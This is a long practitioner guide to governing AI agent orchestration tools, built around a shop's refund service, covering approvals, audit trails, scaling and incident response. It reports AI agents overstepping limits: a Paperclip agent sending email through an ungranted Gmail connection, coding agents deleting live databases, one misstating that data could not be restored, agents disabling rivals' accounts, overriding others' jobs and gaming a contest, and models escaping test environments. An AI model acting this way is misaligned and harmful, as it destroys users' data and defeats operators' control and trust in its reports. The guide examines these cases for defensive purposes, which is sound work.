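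| Revoke a permission during a run | Remove the payments agent's right to pay after its checks and before the payment | The software blocks the payment and records why |
| Export the records | Give the files to someone who doesn't have the tool installed | That person can answer the five audit questions about one refund |
| Look for a way round the gate | Log in as each agent and try every credential and connection it can reach | No payment or email goes out without approval |

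One clean run proves little, especially in a crash test, where the result can depend on when the crash happens. If the shop kills the tool at 20 random moments and never sees a double payment, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%. The shop would need about 300 clean runs to be reasonably confident that the rate is below 1%, which a script can do overnight. The upgrade test needs fewer runs, but it should include going back to the old version, which the shop will want to do if the new one causes problems.

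The last test is the most important, as an incident with Paperclip shows. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Paperclipai package* (2026) includes a report from a user whose agent, run by Paperclip, sent a real email from the user's Gmail account. The user had connected Gmail to ChatGPT but never to Paperclip. Paperclip was running Codex, which could use that connection through the user's OpenAI account. After the user stepped in to stop the work, follow-up messages retracting the email went out too. This is one user's report, but any tool that starts agents under a person's login could have the same problem. The shop should give its agents new accounts with no connections and then check what those accounts can reach.

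Gas Town would probably fail this test on an ordinary laptop. According to its security policy, agents run commands as the user who started them and share access to files. Every agent can therefore read any stored password that the user can read.

### What the makers document and what users have seen

Approvals look similar in the three tools, but the tools differ in who gives them. Gas Town 1.0.0 introduced "Mayor approval gates", under which a worker agent needs the Mayor's permission to expand its task. The README of Gas Town (2026) describes the Mayor as an instance of Claude Code, so one AI agent is approving another, although heise's *Gas Town controls what automated agents are allowed* compares this to having a human in the loop. Another component merges finished work into the main code once the automatic checks pass. Neither step would satisfy a rule that requires a finance manager's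 approval.

Paperclip's *Human control at agent speed* promises much more. Users choose which actions need a person's approval, and each approval applies to one revision of a plan, so changing the plan cancels it. This is close to what the shop wants, because an approval for $250 would not cover a later $430. However, the source is a marketing page, and the Gmail report describes an email that was sent without going through any such approval step.

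Symphony assigns an agent to each open task on a project board, and a person reviews the result (InfoQ, *OpenAI Open-Sources Symphony, a SPEC.md for Autonomous Coding Agent Orchestration*, 2026). The agent also updates the tasks on the board and opens the pull requests (proposed code changes). If the shop used a task's status as its record of approval, an agent might be able to mark its own work "approved", so the shop needs to record approvals somewhere the agent can't write.

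Gas Town has the best-documented records of the three. It keeps tasks in a version-controlled database that an operator can query, and it can export events in OpenTelemetry's format. The events it lists mostly concern sessions, assignments and handoffs, so the shop should check whether they include the arguments of each tool call. The task data also sits in ordinary folders, and the agents share access to files, so an agent could probably alter the record of its own work.

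The table distinguishes between what the makers document, what they only advertise, and what people have seen in use. "Inferred" means the answer follows from the tool's design and the shop should check it.

| Question | Gas Town | Paperclip | Symphony |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version checked | 1.2.1, June 2026 | 2026.626.0, June 2026 | Preview, April 2026 |
| Who approves? | Documented, April: the Mayor, an AI agent | Advertised, June: a person, for the actions the user selects | Documented, April: a person reviews finished work |
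| Audit trail | Documented, April: task history and event export | Advertised, June: logs of every run | Inferred: history of the board and the code |
| Access to state | Documented, April: files and database queries | Advertised, June: run logs and an activity feed | Documented, April: the project board |
| Agent identity | Documented, April: a lasting name for each worker, but commands run as the operator | Seen in a 2026 advisory: agents have their own credentials | Inferred: depends on the login each agent uses for the board |
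| Human users | Documented, April: named workspaces, with no approver or auditor role | Has a login mode; test whether it can limit approvals to named people | Inferred: anyone with access to the board |
| Problems in use | Data loss before April; creator had left by May | Takeover flaw until April; an email sent through an ungranted connection | Some tasks miss the mark, by OpenAI's own account |

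The makers test their software. Gas Town 1.2.0, for example, passed the project's end-to-end and overnight tests before release. Such tests can show that the parts work together, but they don't establish whether an agent can bypass a gate. The shop has only the makers' descriptions of the approval features until it runs its own tests.

### OpenAI's 500% and other users' accounts

In the most striking claim for any of these tools, OpenAI reports that Symphony increased merged pull requests by 500% in some of its teams, to six times the earlier number. The Machine Herald (2026), a news site with articles written by an AI model, adds that the figure covers the first three weeks and that OpenAI disclosed no comparison group.

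That omission leaves several explanations possible. OpenAI doesn't say how it chose the teams. The engineers behind Symphony had already rebuilt their code for agents and invested heavily in automated tests, so the tool may explain only part of the result. Agents may also split work into smaller changes than people do, which would raise the count without increasing useful work. Three weeks is also too short to see how many of those changes later needed repair.

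The increase is probably still real in some form. OpenAI's engineers had found that most people could manage only three to five agent sessions at once before switching between them became a burden, and Symphony removes much of that switching. But people still have to review the results. If a team merged 20 changes a week and spent 15 minutes reviewing each, a sixfold increase in changes would raise its review time from 5 hours a week to 30. Gogia, an analyst quoted in Claw Times, makes the same objection: "Generation scales effortlessly, validation does not." OpenAI concedes that people can no longer nudge an agent during a task, and that ambiguous work still needs an interactive session.

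Developers who built similar setups for themselves report the same bottleneck. In *Orchestrating a One-Person Software Factory*, Groth (2026) describes using one orchestrator agent for each of his projects. In two weeks, his agents made more commits (saved code changes) to one of his apps than he had in five years, and he is now the bottleneck. Like OpenAI, he counts changes, which is weak evidence of their quality.

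There is little independent writing about the three tools, and most of it concerns Gas Town. *Thoughts on Welcome to Gas Town*, a critique from February, objects that the design puts no logic in ordinary code, so every decision needs a call to an agent. For an auditor, that is a bigger drawback than the cost, because an agent may decide differently next time. Yegge describes a communications employee who used Gas Town to build a replacement for a paid software product, and says the employee's company was preparing to switch to the replacement. The story is encouraging about what people can build with the tool, but it comes from the tool's creator and doesn't address whether anyone could audit the result.

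### Reject, confine, wrap or adopt

The evaluation should end in one of four decisions. The shop should reject a tool if the worst failure is serious and nothing can keep real credentials away from the agents, or if nobody could fix a critical flaw. It can confine a promising tool to a sandbox, an isolated machine with invented data and no real credentials. It can wrap the tool, letting it handle coordination but moving enforcement and logging outside it. Or it can adopt the tool and rely on the tool's own gates and records.

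On the evidence so far, the shop shouldn't adopt any of the three for work that touches payments. Gas Town is a poor choice for a new production system because its creator has left and its approvals come from an agent. Symphony belongs in a sandbox, as its label suggests, though the shop could copy its design. Paperclip could go into production for other work if the shop wraps it, installs a current version and keeps it off the public internet.

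Wrapping works best when the outside control sits at the one step that has consequences. *The Agent That Never Merges* (Hutchison, 2026) describes agents that sort reported problems, plan fixes and write code overnight but never merge, so every change waits for a person. The shop could enforce the same limit in its code-hosting service by denying the agents' accounts permission to merge, whatever the orchestration tool allows. Gas Town has an option that leaves merging to GitHub, where the shop could require a named person's approval.

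For refunds, the shop's enforcement point is the outside control, so Paperclip's own gates are convenient but not essential. If Paperclip lost its records or changed their format, the shop would still know who approved each payment.

The two systems can conflict, though. Symphony restarts agents that crash or stall, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI releases Symphony to automate Codex work through Linear*. Any tool with this feature might treat an agent that waits two hours for Petrie as stalled and start a second agent, which could then submit the same refund. The enforcement point should recognise the duplicate by its payment key, and the shop should check how the tool reacts to the reply "pending". Wrapping also adds a connection that somebody has to maintain through every upgrade, and it doesn't stop agents from leaking customer data they are allowed to read.

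### Adopting early or waiting

The main reason to adopt early is to learn. A team that tries Paperclip in a sandbox for a month will find out which approvals its staff can handle and which records they miss, and most of that knowledge will carry over to another tool. Early users can also influence the design, and Yegge credits his early users with helping to pave the way for later ones. The system that an early tool replaces is also seldom well audited. Groth used to copy bug reports from one agent to another by hand and try to remember which agent was changing what, which also leaves a poor record.

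One reason to wait is that other companies may soon offer the same features. In the summer of 2026, the Codex app began letting one agent session start others and send them messages, and Groth built his arrangement on that. A company that had spent the spring connecting its systems to a separate orchestrator might have had to redo that work. Another risk, shown by Gas Town's trouble with Opus 4.7, is that a new model can stop a tool from working even if nobody changes the tool.

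Yegge argues that each application will need its own built-in orchestrator, so nobody will need reusable ones. He has built several orchestrators and is worth listening to, but his evidence is mainly his own experience, and he now works alone on a video game. A small shop may not have anyone who can build and maintain an orchestrator.

Under either argument, waiting for specific evidence makes more sense than waiting for version 1.0.0. That evidence could be six months without data loss, a named security contact, or an upgrade that the organization has tested with work in progress. Early adoption is easiest to justify when one person runs the tool and can undo whatever it does, and harder once several teams depend on it.

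### Planning to leave

The shop should write its exit plan before the tool goes live, while leaving is still cheap. For the refund service, the plan would include:

- The events that trigger a move, such as a critical flaw that stays unfixed for a week or the departure of the main maintainer, and the person who decides.
- A saved copy of the installed version and everything it depends on, so that the shop can still open old data if the download disappears.
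- A nightly export of events, approvals and state in a plain format, with a description of each field.
- A way to stop new work, finish or hand over open requests, and check every payment that got no reply against the payment company's records.
- A rule that unanswered approval requests expire and start again in the new system, so that nobody copies one across as approved.
- A list of all the credentials and connections to revoke, including any that the agents inherited from a person's account.
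- Instructions for handling refunds in the meantime.

The last item may need the most thought. If 2,000 requests a day take four minutes each, they would need 133 staff hours a day, the work of about 17 full-time people. A shop that doesn't have 17 people available has to decide in advance which refunds can wait and what to tell the customers waiting for them.

Some tools are easier to leave than others. A shop that builds on Symphony's specification can replace one implementation with another. Yegge promises that Gas Town users can import their configuration into Gas City and continue working as before, but a shop planning that move should test it on a copy of its system with an approval still pending. It should also time a full rehearsal, because the export alone could take longer than the estimate for the whole move.

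## One operator or several teams: what each scale requires

For governance, the size of an agent system is better measured by how many people have authority over it than by the usual count of agents. A person has authority if they can set a rule, approve an action, or change a prompt or permission. Adding a second such person raises questions that adding another agent doesn't, such as whose rule applies and who can overrule whom. Tools, refund policies and log formats are also riskier to change once several teams depend on them.

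### Counting agents and counting people

The number of possible links between agents grows much faster than the number of agents. Among n agents there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 4 agents have 6 possible links, 30 have 435 and 1,000 have 499,500. If an auditor had to follow messages along all of these links, the number of agents would matter most.

But the builder decides which links exist. An orchestrator with 29 helpers that report only to it has 29 links, not 435. (Shared memory adds hidden links, as the 60-day note did.)

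Anthropic's two computer-checked proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem show how far the number of agents can grow without more people. By Martin's account, the first took one researcher and dozens of agents 11 days, and the second used 1,000 agents with no researcher steering them. "One researcher" is slightly simplified. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* mentions a small team that started the first run and people who occasionally commented on priorities. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* quotes one of their brief instructions, "push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon".

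The larger team mostly needed engineering, and nobody had to work out whose instructions took priority. When 100 agents shared one machine, Anthropic had to stop or restart more than half of the runs because memory, disk space or processing power ran out. It then gave each of the 1,000 agents a separate virtual machine.

Even three agents can come into serious conflict when their instructions differ. In its August 2026 study of multi-agent systems, Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same software, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. The agents disabled one another's accounts and ran scripts that kept killing competing programs. Of the 120 runs with Mythos 5, a recent model, 98% ended in a truce, while most runs with two older models ended by force or never settled.

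The two cases differ in too many ways for a fair comparison, and work on a mathematical proof is unusually easy to govern. The 1,000 agents had no internet access. Software also checked every step of their proof, but it can't check in the same way whether a customer deserved a refund.

### What extra agents change under one person

Adding agents can also cause harm when they all share one goal. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one project manager and eight coders. Each had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but on the test data no program could do both.

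With Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the team's programs had a sepsis detection rate about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. With two less capable models, the gaps were about one and five points. On another task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of any model, so a good result on one task doesn't show that a team is safe on another.

This team had only eight links, all between the manager and a coder, so complicated communication can't explain the result. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of it to diffusion of responsibility. The agents kept to their own tasks, seldom tested the whole program and often didn't act on problems they noticed. Telling every coder to take personal responsibility for safety didn't reliably help, and neither did having agents review one another's work. The most reliable remedy was to name one coder as safety lead, with authority to change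 any file, and have the manager write a safety specification.

The refund service could fail in the same way if each agent did its own job but none checked that the customer got the right refund for the right product. One operator can fix this by making a single agent responsible for that check and letting it stop a payment. Adding agents therefore requires more testing and clearly assigned responsibilities, but not a second operator.

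The simulations by Paliskara and colleagues don't settle the question either. In one, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget. With Claude Opus 5, separate agents for each researcher achieved 30% of the best possible result, while one agent serving everyone achieved 64%. The researchers and their requests were the same in both cases, so the gap shows how much adding agents hurts results when people want different things, but not the effect of adding people.

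### One person who builds, approves and audits

Suppose Joan Petrie runs a shop's refund service alone, though the shop has other staff (all details illustrative). She writes the prompts, sets the policy, approves the large refunds and reads the audit trail. She knows why each rule exists, can correct a prompt in ten minutes and never has to wait for another team. She can't review 120 refunds a day as well as her other work, so she raises the approval threshold from $200 to $500, which leaves her 15 a day to review, or an hour's work.

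Petrie lacks separation of duties, the rule that whoever proposes or performs an action must not also approve or audit it. Suppose the shop promises refunds for 30 days after delivery, but Petrie thinks the 30 days start with the order. She writes that into the prompt, and the service refuses refunds to customers who are entitled to them. When she audits those refusals in March, they all look correct to her because she still misunderstands the policy.

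Petrie, or anyone who stole her login, could also send money to their own card and approve the payment. Less seriously, she might be tempted to switch off a control that slows her down. Anthropic counts "asking the agent to bypass a check they find annoying" as user misuse, and Petrie has no colleague who would notice.

An AI auditor would help with simple slips, such as a refund that matches no order. But agents that run on the same model tend to make the same choices. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents picked the same name for their branch of the code. An auditing agent could therefore misread a policy in the same way the orchestrator did, and Petrie would be writing its instructions too.

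The better remedies involve someone outside the service, such as the shop's accountant. Besides the hourly hashes of the log, the accountant should get the refund statement directly from the payment company, because Petrie could alter a copy that she forwarded.

A delay before an irreversible action is most useful if somebody else hears about the action in time to object. The service could hold each refund over $500 for 24 hours and send the accountant a daily list of held refunds. Changes to Petrie's own rules should wait too, because one higher limit can affect thousands of payments. The accountant could also keep the login that controls the payments agent's $1,000 limit at the payment company, so Petrie can't raise the limit alone.

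Finally, the accountant should review some refunds every month and choose which ones. A small random sample would usually miss a rare error. If 1% of refunds are wrong, the chance that a sample of n contains at least one of them is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

This is 26% for 30 refunds and 63% for 100. At four minutes each, checking 100 refunds would take almost seven hours, so it makes more sense to choose 30 for specific reasons, such as payments to a new card or payments made just after a rule change. The accountant should also look at some refusals, which never appear on the payment company's statement. Comparing those with the shop's published policy would reveal the mistake about the 30 days.

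### Six teams and the same four agents

Now suppose six teams share authority over the service, which still has four agents. Support deals with customers, finance sets the refund limits, and the fraud team keeps a list of suspicious accounts. Marketing writes the emails, the warehouse records returns, and IT runs the tools and the enforcement point. The software has hardly changed, but 15 pairs of teams could now disagree.

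Each team needs its own permissions. Marketing should be able to edit an email without seeing the fraud team's notes or changing a refund limit. The agents' access has to vary by team too, because the records agent now works for several of them. If it can read the fraud notes no matter who asks, marketing can get them through the agent. The enforcement point should therefore check which team a request came from as well as which agent is making the call.

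The teams also need a common event format. Suppose finance logs Petrie's approval at 10:02 local time, and IT logs the payment 18 minutes later in universal time, which is an hour behind. The payment then appears at 9:20, and an auditor who combines the two logs will think the shop paid 42 minutes before anyone approved the payment.

Most published accounts of agents working across departments come from companies that sell agents. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* reports that the retailer Rakuten has used Claude since March 2025, including for agents across its business functions. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* describes a shift from "single-player" work, with one person and one agent, to workspaces that teams share with agents. These accounts make it plausible that several teams increasingly share agents, but suppliers' success stories are weak evidence of how well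 customers control those agents.

One person may also run a system whose chart is full of departments. According to ZenML's *Open-Source Agent Orchestration Platform for Multi-Agent Business Automation* (2026), the creator of Paperclip used the platform to manage its own development, with agents in roles such as chief executive and video writer. One person still reviewed the plans and made the approval decisions. About five weeks after the launch, the creator listed the lack of support for multiple human users among Paperclip's "huge gaps".

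### A register with one owner for each agent

With six teams, nobody can keep track of every agent from memory. The shop needs a register that lists each agent's purpose, owner, deputy, tools, data, current version, last review and dependent teams. The enforcement point should reject calls from any agent that isn't listed. The shop should also compare the register every night with the active accounts at the payment company and the email provider, to find any agents that someone has connected directly.

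The owner can be the agent's existing sponsor. The sepsis experiment indirectly supports having a single owner, since one lead with authority helped more than telling everyone to be responsible. That result concerns agents, but Srinivasan and colleagues took the idea from research on people, including studies of bystanders and of the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster. If an owner leaves and nobody takes over within two weeks, the agent should stop.

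Somebody also has to own the whole result. In the toaster mix-up, the owners of the payments agent and the email agent could both show that their agents did as instructed. Petrie, as owner of the whole refund process, would need the authority to stop any of the four agents, including those owned by other teams.

### When two teams' rules conflict

The support team promises refunds within one day, but the fraud team holds refunds to accounts under investigation for up to five days. When a customer under investigation asks for a $90 refund, the service can't follow both rules. If each team has only written its rule into a prompt, the rule the model follows may vary from one request to the next.

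Even a peaceful settlement between agents can be a problem. In several of Anthropic's runs with the three programming languages, the agents agreed to hold a performance contest. One of them considered which measures would favour its own language while looking neutral. The losing agents then abandoned what their users had asked for, under an agreement that only the agents had negotiated.

The teams should therefore agree on an order of precedence and put it in the enforcement point. Fraud holds might come first, then finance's limits, then support's promises. If the order doesn't cover a conflict, the payment waits until a named person decides, and the audit trail records both rules and the reason for the decision.

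Paliskara and colleagues found that a stated order of priorities helps agents too. In one simulation, four users' agents competed for limited testing machines before a software release and achieved about 80% of the best possible result. Once they had the release manager's priorities and a lead agent that dropped the lowest-ranked item, they reached 97%, though that figure rests on only 15 runs per model. A single agent serving all four users reached 92% or 93%.

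In another simulation, about group orders, Paliskara and colleagues stopped agents from placing an order until they had read one another's messages. This rescued more failed orders than rerunning them did. Similarly, the enforcement point could refuse any payment until it has checked the fraud team's current holds.

Good overall results can hide that one team's agent is overriding another's. In the simulation with the shared computing budget, agents based on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs without it. Permissions should therefore let each agent cancel only its own team's work.

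### Changing shared prompts and tools

Suppose the support team asks IT to sort order search results newest first. Both teams are acting reasonably, and the change suits support staff. But the orchestrator is prompted to use the first order in the results, so customers start getting refunds for the wrong product.

To prevent this, whoever proposes a change should look up which agents use the prompt or tool and get approval from those agents' owners. IT can then run some past refunds through the new version, with the payment company disconnected, and compare the results. Nobody should approve their own change, which is an easy rule to follow with six teams.

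Asking all six teams about every change would be slow. If each owner replies within a day 90% of the time, independently of the others, two owners will both reply within a day 81% of the time, but all six will do so only 53% of the time. The shop should ask only the owners the change affects. IT also needs permission to restore the previous version immediately in an emergency and tell the owners afterwards.

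### A central platform or rules run by each team

With a central platform, one group runs the enforcement point, the register and the audit trail for everyone. Auditors get one format and IT has to fix a flaw only once, but every team has to wait for that group, and a platform failure stops all six teams. If each team runs its own controls, it can act faster and write rules that suit its work. But gaps appear where work passes from one team to another, which is where auditors most need the records to connect.

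The simulations offer a little indirect evidence. When Paliskara and colleagues added a lead agent to groups sharing a computing budget, groups of every size did better, whether the lead controlled all the jobs or could only give advice. So central direction may help even without central control. In the sepsis experiment, however, telling coders to report safety concerns to the manager didn't close the gap. A central team that waits for reports similarly depends on others to notice problems.

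For the refund service, it seems best for IT to run the shared infrastructure and for each team to write its own rules, which can tighten the shared ones but never loosen them. If finance sets a limit of $200 per refund, marketing can set a limit of $25 for its goodwill payments, but it needs finance's approval to go above $200. IT shouldn't be able to approve refunds, because it could then both send money and control the record of the payment.

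### What each scale needs

| Requirement | One operator | Six teams |
|---|---|---|
| Audit trail written outside the agents | Needed now | Needed now |
| Hashes sent to an outsider | Needed now | Needed now |
| Regular review by someone outside the service | Needed now | Needed now |
| One agent assigned to check the whole refund | Needed now | Needed now |
| Delay before the operator's own rule changes take effect | Needed now | Not needed if a second person approves them |
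| Version history for prompts and tools | Needed now | Needed now |
| Approval of changes by the affected owners | Not needed | Needed now |
| Separate permissions for each team | Needed later, when a second person joins | Needed now |
| Register of agents with named owners | Needed later; a short list will do for four agents | Needed now |
| Common event format | Needed later, when a second team keeps logs | Needed now |
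| Order of precedence between teams' rules | Not needed | Needed now |
| Full-time platform staff | Not needed | Needed later, if IT can't keep up |

### Signs that one operator is no longer enough

Petrie should watch for events that give someone else authority over the service or a right to examine it:

- A second person approves refunds, even as holiday cover. That person needs a separate login.
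- An agent starts to use another team's data. The two teams should agree on what it may read and who may see the answers.
- An outside auditor asks for records. The auditor, not Petrie, should choose what to examine.
- Somebody else edits a prompt or a tool. From then on, changes need a second person's approval.
- Nobody can explain a refund while Petrie is away. She can test this by taking a week off.

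Some of these changes can happen without anyone deciding to make them. Paliskara and colleagues point to recent products that bring several people's agents together, such as Slack Code, which puts agents in team channels. If Petrie adds the orchestrator to the support team's channel to save time, everyone in the channel may be able to tell it to refund a customer.

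## Investigating an incident and testing the records beforehand

Suppose a customer of the illustrative shop writes at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday that she asked for a $40 refund on a cracked kettle but received $90 for a toaster that works. At 4 p.m. the day before, IT had changed the order search to list the newest order first instead of the best match. Joan Petrie, who owns the refund process, doesn't yet know that this change is connected to the wrong refund.

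### From complaint to repair

Petrie should first stop further harm. She pauses the payments agent, since customers can wait a few hours for their money, and leaves the other three running. Killing the agent's process instead could destroy anything it had not yet saved. Saul (2026), who manages an incident response team for Amazon's cloud customers, recommends preparing a decision tree in advance that covers what a company can isolate without breaking production and what harm doing nothing would cause. If 5% of requests come from customers with more than one recent order, leaving the payments agent running could cause about four wrong refunds an hour.

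The next step is to preserve the evidence before anyone tries to fix the fault. Petrie has IT suspend automatic deletion, copy the audit trail, saved state, prompts and model inputs, and note who made the copies and when. The accountant checks the trail against the hashes that the service emails every hour. In its readiness check, SANS, a security training organisation, asks whether a company could prove that nobody had tampered with its files, or only say that it had found no sign of tampering. With the emailed hashes, the shop can prove that nobody has tampered with the entries they cover.

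Petrie then rebuilds the timeline from several sources.

| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 16:00 | IT's new order search goes live | Version history |
| Tuesday 9:12:02 | Customer asks for $40 back on a kettle | Support inbox |
| 9:12:14 | Records agent finds two orders and lists the toaster first | Audit trail |
| 9:12:25 | Orchestrator tells the payments agent to refund $90 for the toaster | Audit trail |
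| 9:12:33 | Payment company sends $90 | Payment company's statement |
| 9:12:40 | Email agent confirms the $90 | Email provider's log |
| 11:00 | Customer reports the mistake | Support inbox |

The first row has no run identifier because the change happened outside any request. Anyone who collected only this run's events would miss it.

The first wrong step is the earliest one that produced a wrong output from a correct input. To find it, Petrie works forward from the customer's message and compares each step with something the agents didn't write. The records agent's answer matches the order database. The orchestrator received a message about a kettle but chose a toaster, so the error starts there. To find out why, IT runs the request 50 times with the old search and 50 times with the new one, on a test system with no connection to the payment company. If the orchestrator picks the toaster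 48 times with the new search and never with the old one, the change to the search very probably triggered the mistake.

The refund complied with all five of the shop's rules. The $90 was below the approval limit and no more than the toaster's price, the payment check came before the refund, and the confirmation came after it and went to the right address. The shop evidently needs a sixth rule, that the refunded product must be the one the customer asked about. IT did break a different rule by changing a shared tool without approval from the orchestrator's owner.

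That also helps to assign responsibility. The payments agent sent the money as instructed. The orchestrator chose the wrong order because it followed a prompt to use the first result. If Petrie stopped there, the shop would rewrite the prompt, but IT's next change could cause the same problem. The finding should therefore include the orchestrator's choice, the prompt behind it and the missing approval.

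The repair starts with checking whether other customers were affected. Of the roughly 1,580 requests the service handled between the change and the complaint, about 79 came from customers with several orders. Checking those at four minutes each takes just over five hours. IT restores the old search, the orchestrator's owner corrects the prompt, and the new rule is added to the enforcement point. The shop asks this customer to return $50 and records the correction as a new event. Before payments resume, IT tests the 79 requests on the repaired version.

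### Automating the search for the first wrong step

An investigator with hundreds of failed runs can't trace the cause of each failure by hand, so researchers have tried to automate the task. They usually start with Who&When, a benchmark that Shaokun Zhang, Ming Yin and colleagues published in 2025. It contains transcripts of failed multi-agent runs, labelled with the agent responsible and the step where the decisive error occurred. A language model has to identify both.

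A model can look for the error in a transcript by reading the whole transcript at once, judging one step at a time, or repeatedly choosing the half that contains the error. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports baseline results for these methods on complete transcripts.

| How the model reads the transcript | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 54.3% | 12.5% |
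| One step at a time | 35.2% | 25.5% |
| Repeated halving | 44.1% | 24.0% |

The method that was best at identifying the agent was worst at identifying the step, and even the best result for steps was wrong about three times in four. Petrie could use such a tool to decide where to look first, but she should check its answer before including it in a finding.

Newer methods may do better than these baselines. Some rerun a failed task with something changed to see whether the outcome differs, and others use a model trained specifically to trace errors. But part of the difficulty is that transcripts often record what each agent said but not which earlier information it relied on. The refund service's audit trail has a field that records what each payment's arguments were based on, which should make errors easier to trace for both people and software.

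### Recovering authorship when the logs are gone

All the methods above need a log. Nian and colleagues developed a method for cases where only the final text survives, such as when somebody has pasted a report by several agents into an email. Each agent has a secret key, which software uses to slightly shift the probabilities of the next token as the agent writes. Readers shouldn't notice, but over many tokens the choices form a pattern that an auditor with the key can detect.

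The auditor slides a window along the text and scores it for each agent. With x(j, a) as the fit between token j and the pattern of agent a, and w as the number of tokens in the window, the score at position t is

f(t, a) = [x(t, a) + x(t+1, a) + … + x(t+w−1, a)] / w

The agent with the highest score probably wrote that stretch. Where the highest-scoring agent changes, the method looks for a boundary between the two agents' contributions.

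In tests with four to six agents arranged in a star, a chain or a tree, the method attributed 81.8% to 86.7% of tokens to the right agent. Language models using only the text reached at most 32.1%. The signals made no statistically significant difference to accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems, though that test used only one small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

Knowing which agent wrote a passage doesn't establish which agent caused a failure. On Who&When, Nian and colleagues removed all the agents' names, used the hidden signals to restore them, and then asked a model which agent was responsible. It was right in 21.51% to 24.45% of cases, depending on how it read the transcript, compared with 0% to 4.17% without the signals. The signals clearly help, but picking one of the refund service's four agents at random would be right 25% of the time, although the benchmark's teams are different.

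This method can't replace a log even if its accuracy improves. A payment isn't text, so it carries no signal, and neither does an approval. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian and colleagues accept that recovery can't check whether anyone followed a rule or repair an altered record. Every agent must also have its key before it writes anything, which requires control over how the model picks its words. A company that buys its models may not have that control. Heavy rewriting gradually weakens the signal, and the method isn't designed to withstand someone who forges or suppresses the signal.

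For the $90 refund, the confirmation email would be the only text outside the shop. The method might correctly identify the email agent as its author, but the authorship was not in doubt.

### Agents that damaged live systems

In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, an investor who was using it to build an application. He had told the agent to make no changes, but nothing outside the agent enforced that instruction. The agent also wrongly told him that he couldn't restore the data. Replit responded by separating customers' development databases from their live ones.

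A similar deletion in April 2026 was harder to reverse. PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations and payments. According to the AI Incident Database's report *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), a coding agent ran into a credential problem during a routine task in the company's test environment. Instead of asking anyone, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. The volume held the live database. The founder's account, Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, says the same call also deleted all the volume's backups.

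Several safeguards were missing. gu-log's *9 Seconds to Wipe Production* (2026) reports that Railway's interface required no confirmation and that Railway kept backups inside the volume they were meant to protect. PocketOS had created the access token for routine work on domain names, and Crane said the company would never have stored it if it had known the token could delete live data. The most recent backup PocketOS could recover was three months old.

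Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reports that Railway later restored the data and extended its 48-hour delay on deletions. Botcrawl adds that the delay now covers requests made by software. PocketOS also lacked an accurate record of what each of its credentials could do. Saul's advice on preparing for incidents begins with a list of all such credentials. The case is also a good reason to keep the refund service's audit trail on separate storage, so that deleting the order database can't also delete the evidence.

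Crane asked the agent to explain itself and published the reply. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, the agent wrote that it had guessed instead of checking. That is plausible, but like any agent's account of its own actions, it is weaker evidence than the recorded request to Railway. Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government* reports that US guidance similarly treats AI outputs as derived data, not as authoritative records of events. Under that guidance, agencies should also preserve the link between each output and the original record. If Petrie has a model summarise the timeline, she should keep the summary separate from the events and include the event numbers as citations.

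Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies said models they were testing had escaped from their test environments and hacked real organisations in summer 2026. Security experts told him that the environments lacked adequate technical controls and outside monitoring of what the models could reach. Many of the companies' own researchers think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened, an estimate so vague that it suggests the companies' records were too poor to count them.

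### The US agencies' practices for incidents

Those escapes led to the most detailed federal guidance so far on securing such tests. In October, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, published ten voluntary practices in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), where "super intelligence" again means AI. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but the agencies say they may also apply to deployers.

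They define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's rules or controls. Unauthorised payments can count, so splitting a $250 refund to avoid the approval rule would probably be a control incident. The toaster refund probably isn't one, because the orchestrator simply chose the wrong order. The definition excludes actions an attacker prompted, for example through instructions hidden in an email. The shop shouldn't copy that exclusion into its own plan, because it won't know whether an attacker was involved until it has investigated.

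The table lists the practices by stage, with a possible version for the refund service.

| Stage | The agencies' practices | At the refund service |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Technical controls; staff and organisational readiness | Narrow permissions, a way to pause payments, regular drills |
| Detect | Monitor for unexpected activity; validate and secure the monitors | An alert for unusual refund totals, tested with a fake refund |
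| Respond | Collect, retain and analyse evidence; mitigate and shut down undesired activity | Copies of the trail and state; a paused payments agent |
| Recover | Verify and strengthen containment before resuming | A test of the repaired version and a check of every credential |
| Report | Coordinate with affected parties; notify government; share information publicly | Messages to customers and the payment company, and any report the law requires |

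*Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) presents the practices as a sequence, with those on evidence before the one on shutdown. A laboratory might reasonably want to capture what an agent is doing before intervening. But the shop should pause first, because a pause keeps the state intact and each hour of delay produces more wrong refunds. The agencies want organisations to consult all ten practices throughout an incident, so the order needn't be rigid.

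Investigators need more evidence than the log. NIST, NSA and CISA ask organisations to map unauthorised channels between systems and "persistence mechanisms", which are places where an agent's influence could survive a restart. Johnson explains that agents could use these to leave notes and work together in secret. At the shop, an investigator should copy the shared memory and any scheduled jobs as well as the audit trail, because an old note can cause the same wrong refund after everything else is fixed.

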